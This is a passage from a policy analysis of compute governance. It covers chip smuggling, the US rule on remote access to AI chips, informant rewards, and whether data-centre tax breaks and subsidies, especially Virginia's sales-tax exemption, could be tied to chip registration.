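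Malaysia is also planning something closer to a register. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare the two. If a data centre had imported 10,000 chips but drew only enough power for 6,000, officials could ask about the other 4,000, although those chips might be idle rather than missing.

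### Paying informants and private plaintiffs

CNAS recommends rewarding informants to make up for the lack of inspectors. Its model is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. That programme has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011. Because each informant receives between 10% and 30% of the penalty, CNAS calculates that their tips contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties.

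The chip bill the Senate passed in May 2026 uses the same percentages. An informant would receive between $20 million and $60 million from a $200 million penalty, more than most employees could expect for keeping quiet.

But the financial regulator mostly deals with companies that have American assets and want to stay in business. An informant who exposes a chip smuggler abroad may get nothing, because the reward comes from fines that the authorities actually collect. A guaranteed minimum payment would help, but it might attract false reports. The problem would be smaller for a domestic compute tax, because if a firm had 300 undeclared chips, the authorities could seize and sell them.

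CNAS also proposes letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Unlike a tip waiting in a queue, a lawsuit could proceed even if the agency had no one free to investigate. It would still need admissible evidence and a court able to enforce its judgment.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

American export controls left a much larger gap that required no smuggling. They stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips, but for years they didn't cover renting. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user.

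National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as sales to China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese customers. This shift is a clear case of leakage. Some of the chips probably went on to China illegally, but Chinese customers could use many of them remotely.

The licensing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It applies when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a cluster between two connected sites. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to such companies,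 as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The rule makes suppliers responsible for asking data centres about their customers and keeping the answers, and it treats a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This is third-party reporting, so BIS doesn't have to measure what every chip does. BIS also has leverage, because data centres depend on future deliveries of chips. Operators that already serve the affected companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may face restrictions on future exports, which would be a major loss for an operator that wants to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips.

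It is less clear whether suppliers can verify the answers. The final customer may be several companies away from the one that signs the contract, and as Ansari's review noted, no cloud provider can add up what a customer rents from its competitors. The rule also depends partly on purpose, because it exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Renting the same chips would require a licence for training a language model but not for recommending videos. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers remote access used to train models later supplied to the affected companies, which would be even harder to check from a rental invoice.

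The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules always prohibited supplying chips for such rentals. But it had supported a bill, which Congress hasn't enacted, to give it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale points out that this fits poorly with the claim that it already had that authority. Data centres that relied on BIS's earlier advice may well challenge its current position in court.

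The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year. Even a tenth of that would exceed the $3.2 billion gap in the Malaysian trade data, which suggests that lawful rental may have become a bigger channel than smuggling. However, the forecast is one bank's guess and includes planned growth that might never have happened.

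Kress said the rule wouldn't affect Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If she is right, the rule will change who uses the chips but not how many are in use. While chips are in short supply, a tax on only some users would likewise shift chips to other users without reducing the total.

### Did the controls push demand out of sight?

Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Hawaii, describes the overseas data centres and server suppliers used by Chinese companies as a "black compute network" that lacks the visibility and safeguards lawful sales would bring. A compute tax could also push computing into channels with less visibility and fewer safeguards.

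The smuggling figures give this some support. Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to faster models. Lawful buyers were also switching to faster chips, so not all of the increase from faster models was a response to the controls.

Rented compute fits the description less well. A large data centre in Malaysia is visible, receives electricity bills and invoices its customers. American officials may not have known who the final customers were, but they could find the building and, as the new rule shows, put pressure on its owner. Both are much harder to do with a smuggled server in China.

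Prices also show much of the demand went unmet. If smugglers and foreign data centres had fully replaced the lawful trade, Chinese buyers wouldn't be facing prices five or six times the American level. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute installed since 2022 at about 10%, including chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States. The controls aren't the only reason for that difference, but they very likely reduced China's total.

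Whether a reduction in chips is worth the loss of visibility depends on the aim. The US government wants to limit China's AI capacity, and for that purpose a smuggled chip does about as much harm as a licensed one, so any reduction in the total helps. A safety regulator would also care how many chips are hidden. Epoch's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a third of them smuggled. Suppose it would otherwise have had 4 million, all registered. From the regulator's point of view, the controls would then have made things worse if a hidden chip did more than four times the harm of a registered one.

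Some buyers also turned to hardware that attracts less attention. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that after the crackdown, five-year-old servers with Nvidia's A100 chip tripled in price in China, to as much as $82,000, and buyers adapted gaming cards for AI work. The largest shift was to an Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of these cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is more than six times the number of chips that Epoch estimates smugglers brought in over two years, though each card is less powerful. A compute tax that exempted cards like these could lose more of its base to them than to smuggling.

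## Subsidies and tax breaks for compute, and whether their conditions are checked

A government that can't easily find hidden chips could pay their owners to declare them. Many governments already give data-centre owners money or tax relief, mostly to attract jobs and investment. The results of these schemes give some idea of whether operators respond to payments and whether governments check what they have paid for.

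### What a tax break is worth to a data centre

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, models a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries. It projects the centre's earnings and spending over twelve years, adds a resale value of eight times yearly operating earnings, and discounts future money at about 6% a year. The American data centre is worth about $10 billion in this model. The table shows how much of that value it loses when one assumption is changed at a time.

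| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |
| No bonus depreciation (an early tax deduction for equipment) | $61 million |

State tax incentives are worth slightly less than opening a data center six months sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should shorten the wait for permits and grid connections instead of subsidizing a profitable industry.

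The model calculates what should matter to a rational investor and doesn't test what investors did. It assumes that a chip initially rents for $10 an hour, is busy 70% of the time and earns the same in every country. It also assumes that owners replace their chips every four years and that each new generation is about as profitable as the last. The building times are partly subjective and leave out early land permitting, which is hard to compare between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in the times for countries outside the United States. The estimates for short delays can also be erratic, because the model counts money by the year and a delay may push a huge chip purchase into the next year.

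The ranking is probably more useful for comparing countries than neighbouring American states. A typical project takes 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany, a gap that no ordinary tax break would make up for. But if two states could connect a data centre equally quickly, $338 million might well determine which one is chosen.

In the same model, a 5% rise in revenue increases the data centre's value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue lowers the value in the same proportion, a 3% receipts tax that the operator couldn't pass on to customers would reduce that value by about $510 million, nearly as much as a one-year delay. A tax too small to make hiding chips worthwhile could still affect where companies build.

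### What Virginia got for its money

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Since 2010 it has exempted large ones from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment and generators. In the 2025 financial year, operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases and $1.9 billion in tax savings, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). That is a discount of about 6%. On a $30,000 chip, the discount is roughly $1,800, or 7 cents an hour over 25,000 hours of use.

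The legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated in *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) that the exemption had caused up to 90% of data centre investment. JLARC used a scale, developed by the economist Timothy Bartik, that estimates an incentive's likely influence from its size. The exemption was worth about 21% of data centres' estimated operating costs over 20 years, which is large for an incentive. The scale does not account for Virginia's other attractions, such as its fibre-optic network and cheap power.

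The auditors' other evidence was weaker. Company representatives told them that the exemption was the deciding factor when sites had similar costs, but the companies had an interest in keeping it. Investment also rose as Virginia made more data centres eligible, but cloud computing was growing quickly at the time, and JLARC calls this pattern only suggestive.

The 90% figure matters because the Virginia Department of Taxation still uses it. The department expects the investments of 2024 and 2025 to bring the state and its localities $5.3 billion in tax over five years. Subtracting the exemption's $3.2 billion cost leaves $2.1 billion. The department assumes that a tenth of the investment would have come without the exemption and paid full tax, yielding about $0.9 billion. The exemption therefore appears to gain Virginia nearly $1.3 billion.

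That gain disappears if the exemption caused less than about 75% of the investment. If it caused half, Virginia would have collected $4.3 billion without the exemption, twice what the state can expect to collect with it. Nobody has measured the share well enough to rule out either a gain or a loss.

Other calculations are less favourable. JLARC found that the state recovered 72 cents for each dollar of tax it gave up between 2010 and 2017. An opinion column, Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd* (2026), reports a later JLARC figure of 48 cents. The AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*, a campaign page against these tax breaks, says the few states that have done the calculation lose between 52 and 70 cents per dollar. The taxation department calculates a return of about $1.70 mainly because it includes local taxes, which make up two-thirds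 of the revenue it expects.

All these estimates concern investment in Virginia, so a data centre that would otherwise have gone to North Carolina counts as a success for the exemption, even though total compute hasn't changed. By 2019, 28 states had some form of sales-tax exemption for data centres and another five had no sales tax. When most states offer the same discount, it has less effect on where data centres are built and mostly makes equipment cheaper. In the invented compute market, cutting the price of a chip-hour by 7 cents raises use from 150,000 to 157,000 hours a month.

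Virginia now subsidises data centres through a tax exemption and also taxes their electricity. The new tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 1.4 cents per hour for an H100, which is a fifth of what the exemption saves the owner.

### What Virginia checked

To get the exemption, a data-centre company signs an agreement with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership (VEDP), the state's business-promotion agency. The company must usually invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs paying one and a half times the local average wage, generally within three years. It can use the exemption immediately but must repay the tax if it misses the targets. VEDP's *Interim status report on Data Center Retail Sales & Use Tax Exemption* (2020) lists each project and says whether it has reached the job and investment minimums.

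The auditors found in 2019 that some companies reported jobs and spending only up to the required minimum. A company that had promised to spend $150 million but spent $1 billion could report only $150 million and still meet its obligations. Companies also stopped reporting after the first few years, although they could use the exemption until 2035.

As a result, the state badly underestimated how much tax revenue it was giving up. Earlier estimates valued the exemption at $80 million to $100 million a year. With better reporting, the estimates rose to between $412 million and $685 million, though real growth may explain some of the increase.

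In 2021 Virginia's legislature required every company using the exemption to report each year, and all of them did so for 2024 and 2025. But the Virginia Department of Taxation says the figures are self-reported and "not independently validated". Some companies claimed more relief than their reported equipment purchases would justify, possibly because they had counted cooling equipment as construction. Without an audit, nobody can tell whether this was an innocent mistake.

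The public can't check either, because the law bars the state from publishing figures that would identify a company. WYDaily (2025) describes a report that recommends states disclose each recipient's name, how much it receives and whether it met its job and investment goals.

A compute regulator would learn fairly little even from accurate reports. VEDP's *Data Center Retail Sales & Use Tax Exemption* says that data centres and their tenants must record their investment, jobs, wages and spending on exempt equipment. These requirements don't include the number of chips or their use. The number of jobs is a particularly poor guide to computing capacity, since a data centre that doubles its chips may need hardly any more staff.

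Virginia has considered attaching more conditions to its exemption. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) points out that the exemption is valuable enough to influence how data centres behave, and one of its policy options would require them to meet an energy management standard. A 2026 bill would have limited the exemption to companies that met renewable energy and storage goals, but it failed in the state Senate, according to The Franklin News-Post.

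Some senators wanted to end the exemption. Cville Right Now reports that Governor Abigail Spanberger refused because the state had signed contracts and data-centre owners might sue. A government that wants chip registration in return for a tax break should therefore write it into the first contract. The 2021 law shows that a state can sometimes add reporting duties later, but companies would probably resist more expensive conditions more strongly.

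### The federal tax breaks Congress may withdraw

American companies can usually deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profit over several years. Bonus depreciation lets them deduct all of it in the first year. At the 21% federal rate, deducting a $30,000 chip saves a profitable company $6,300 in tax either way. Getting the full saving in the first year, instead of in five equal yearly parts, is worth about $670 at 6% interest. This is why ending bonus depreciation does so little damage in Carnegie's model.

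Five proposals would end it for data centres, according to Mayer Brown. Wyden, Moreno and Gallego each include this in their plans for new excise taxes, and the other two proposals come from Warner and a group of 30 House Democrats. All except Warner's would also exclude data centres from Opportunity Zones, which give tax relief for investment in poorer areas. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed the same exclusion. Wyden would also limit data centres' use of the research tax credit and of real estate investment trusts, which are property companies that pay little or no corporate tax on the profits they distribute.

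Warner would let a data centre keep bonus depreciation if it had a sufficiently high LEED certification, which is a rating for environmentally friendly buildings. Carnegie estimates that keeping the tax break would be worth about $61 million to a 100-megawatt data centre, so many owners would probably seek certification if it cost less. Warner's condition would also bring in an outside assessor, which Virginia's exemption doesn't. But the assessor would be rating the building, so a data centre could be certified whatever its chips were doing, and even if some of them were missing from its tax return.

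Congress could use the same design for chips by allowing the early deduction only for registered ones. But the early deduction is worth $670 a chip, or less than 3 cents an hour, so the ordinary deduction would be a much stronger incentive. A firm that keeps a chip out of its accounts can't deduct its cost and gives up $6,300, or 25 cents an hour over the chip's life.

In the invented market, suppose hiding a chip costs its owner 25 cents an hour in lost deductions, 7 cents in lost sales-tax relief and 20 cents in expected penalties. The total is 52 cents, so the owner gains nothing by hiding the chip to avoid a 50-cent levy. The tax benefits work like the refundable deposit, except that the government already provides them.

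The example works only if the levy office sees the same records as the income-tax office. Otherwise, a firm could deduct all 1,000 chips on one return and declare 700 on the other. It could also describe the chips as ordinary office computers. The threat of losing the deduction is weaker for start-ups that run on investors' money and make no profit, because they gain nothing from a deduction this year.

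### Payments that steer how compute is used

The American tax breaks reward companies for building data centres. Other governments set conditions on who uses the chips or which chips they use, and some of these conditions are much easier for officials to check than others.

Some Chinese local governments discount electricity for data centres that use Chinese-made chips. An official can check this condition by reading purchase records or looking inside the servers, without knowing what the chips compute. Checking is harder when a building has both Chinese and foreign chips behind one electricity meter, because the owner could claim the discount on all the power. An owner with smuggled Nvidia servers might also keep them at another address and never apply for the discount there.

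To claim the vouchers and refunds that Chinese cities offer for rented computing, a firm has to show what it bought and from whom, which also gives the city some information about the seller. But a buyer and seller could agree on an inflated invoice and share the subsidy, and an invoice for 10,000 chip-hours doesn't prove that anyone used them. The city would need the provider's usage logs to tell whether it was paying for idle machines.

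India subsidises access to AI chips, while the United States and Britain give researchers time on public machines. Misuse is probably easier to detect in these schemes because whoever runs the machines can see which account used them and for how long. Officials still have to judge whether a project described as medical research is in fact medical research. But they learn almost nothing about unregistered hardware from these schemes, since the government or its contractor already knows where the chips are. The schemes might reduce demand for hidden chips among people who only want cheap computing, but not among those who want privacy.

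These programmes seem to lack public audits like Virginia's, so it is hard to say how much of the subsidised computing is misused or idle.

India also offers foreign data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday if they serve customers abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an eligible 100-megawatt data centre could save more than half a billion dollars, about as much as it would gain by opening a year earlier. A large enough tax break can therefore make up for a slower opening. To enforce the condition, India needs to know where the customers are, which American regulators have found difficult to establish when chips are rented. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it is unwise to promise anything for 20 years when AI may change the economy so quickly.

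Britain's AI Growth Zones offer discounted electricity, faster planning decisions and faster grid connections. The government hopes to shorten the wait for a connection by up to five years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments reserve this kind of faster treatment for projects that meet criteria such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades.

Chip registration could be another criterion. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 chips on just over 200 megawatts in December 2025, so a 100-megawatt site might hold 50,000. Opening a year sooner would then be worth nearly $11,000 per chip, more than the $7,500 deposit considered earlier. It would also cost the government little.

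However, a fast lane works as a reward only once. After the data centre is connected, the government can't take back the time saved, so it would need another penalty for an owner that stopped updating the register. Applications can also be misleading. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay for them. A free register with a reward attached might similarly fill up with chips that nobody has bought.

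### Who would register for a payment

Making benefits conditional on registration should lead owners to identify themselves, so the authority doesn't have to search for them. Virginia is fairly good evidence for this. About 90% of the data centre industry there uses the exemption, according to JLARC, and users now file yearly reports in return for a 6% discount. In Russia, where registered miners can face higher electricity prices, perhaps 3% of miners registered. The two groups aren't really comparable, because large data centres are hard to hide anyway and many Russian miners had been stealing power. Still, it makes sense that more owners register when it saves them money.

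Programmes like Virginia's can also reach smaller firms. The firm with 1,000 chips would have spent $30 million on them, far below the $150 million minimum, but it could qualify as a tenant in a larger company's data centre. By mid-2017, 135 of the exemption's 159 users were tenants. A small firm in its own building would get nothing, so it would have no reason to come forward.

The objection is that owners with the most to hide don't have to apply. By registering the 300 chips it could otherwise hide, the firm would save a one-time $540,000 or so in sales tax. Under the 50-cent levy, hiding them saves $1.31 million every year. If nothing else changed, the firm would claim the exemption on 700 chips and pay sales tax on the rest. Without a levy it would register all 1,000, since it would have nothing to lose. Paying owners to register therefore works best when the register isn't used to charge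 anyone, so it is better suited to improving visibility than to raising money.

A tax break for registering hardware works worst for safety. A developer that expects an inspector to stop its training run won't give up the run for a 6% discount on chips. It might even register most of its machines to look respectable. Virginia's experience doesn't show how common this is, because data centres there had no comparable reason to hide. The 10% or so that don't use the state's exemption may be too small to qualify.

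Registration can still help find such a developer by shortening the list of places to search. When Virginia's auditors needed a list of the state's data centres in 2024, they started with the air-pollution permits that data centres need for their diesel generators. They checked the addresses against property records, company websites and maps of the industry, and found a few more sites that looked like data centres but didn't match any permit. If an authority had 200 sites on a list like this and 180 were already on the chip register, it could send its inspectors to the other 20. An owner who stayed off the register would then be much more likely to be inspected than under random audits.

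This wouldn't reveal 300 undeclared chips in a building that was already registered. To find them, the authority would have to compare purchases with electricity use, as Malaysian officials may soon be able to do. Virginia may also be able to do this, because data centres that report their equipment spending now also owe tax on their electricity. The tax covers power from a utility and qualifying power that the data centres generate themselves, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).
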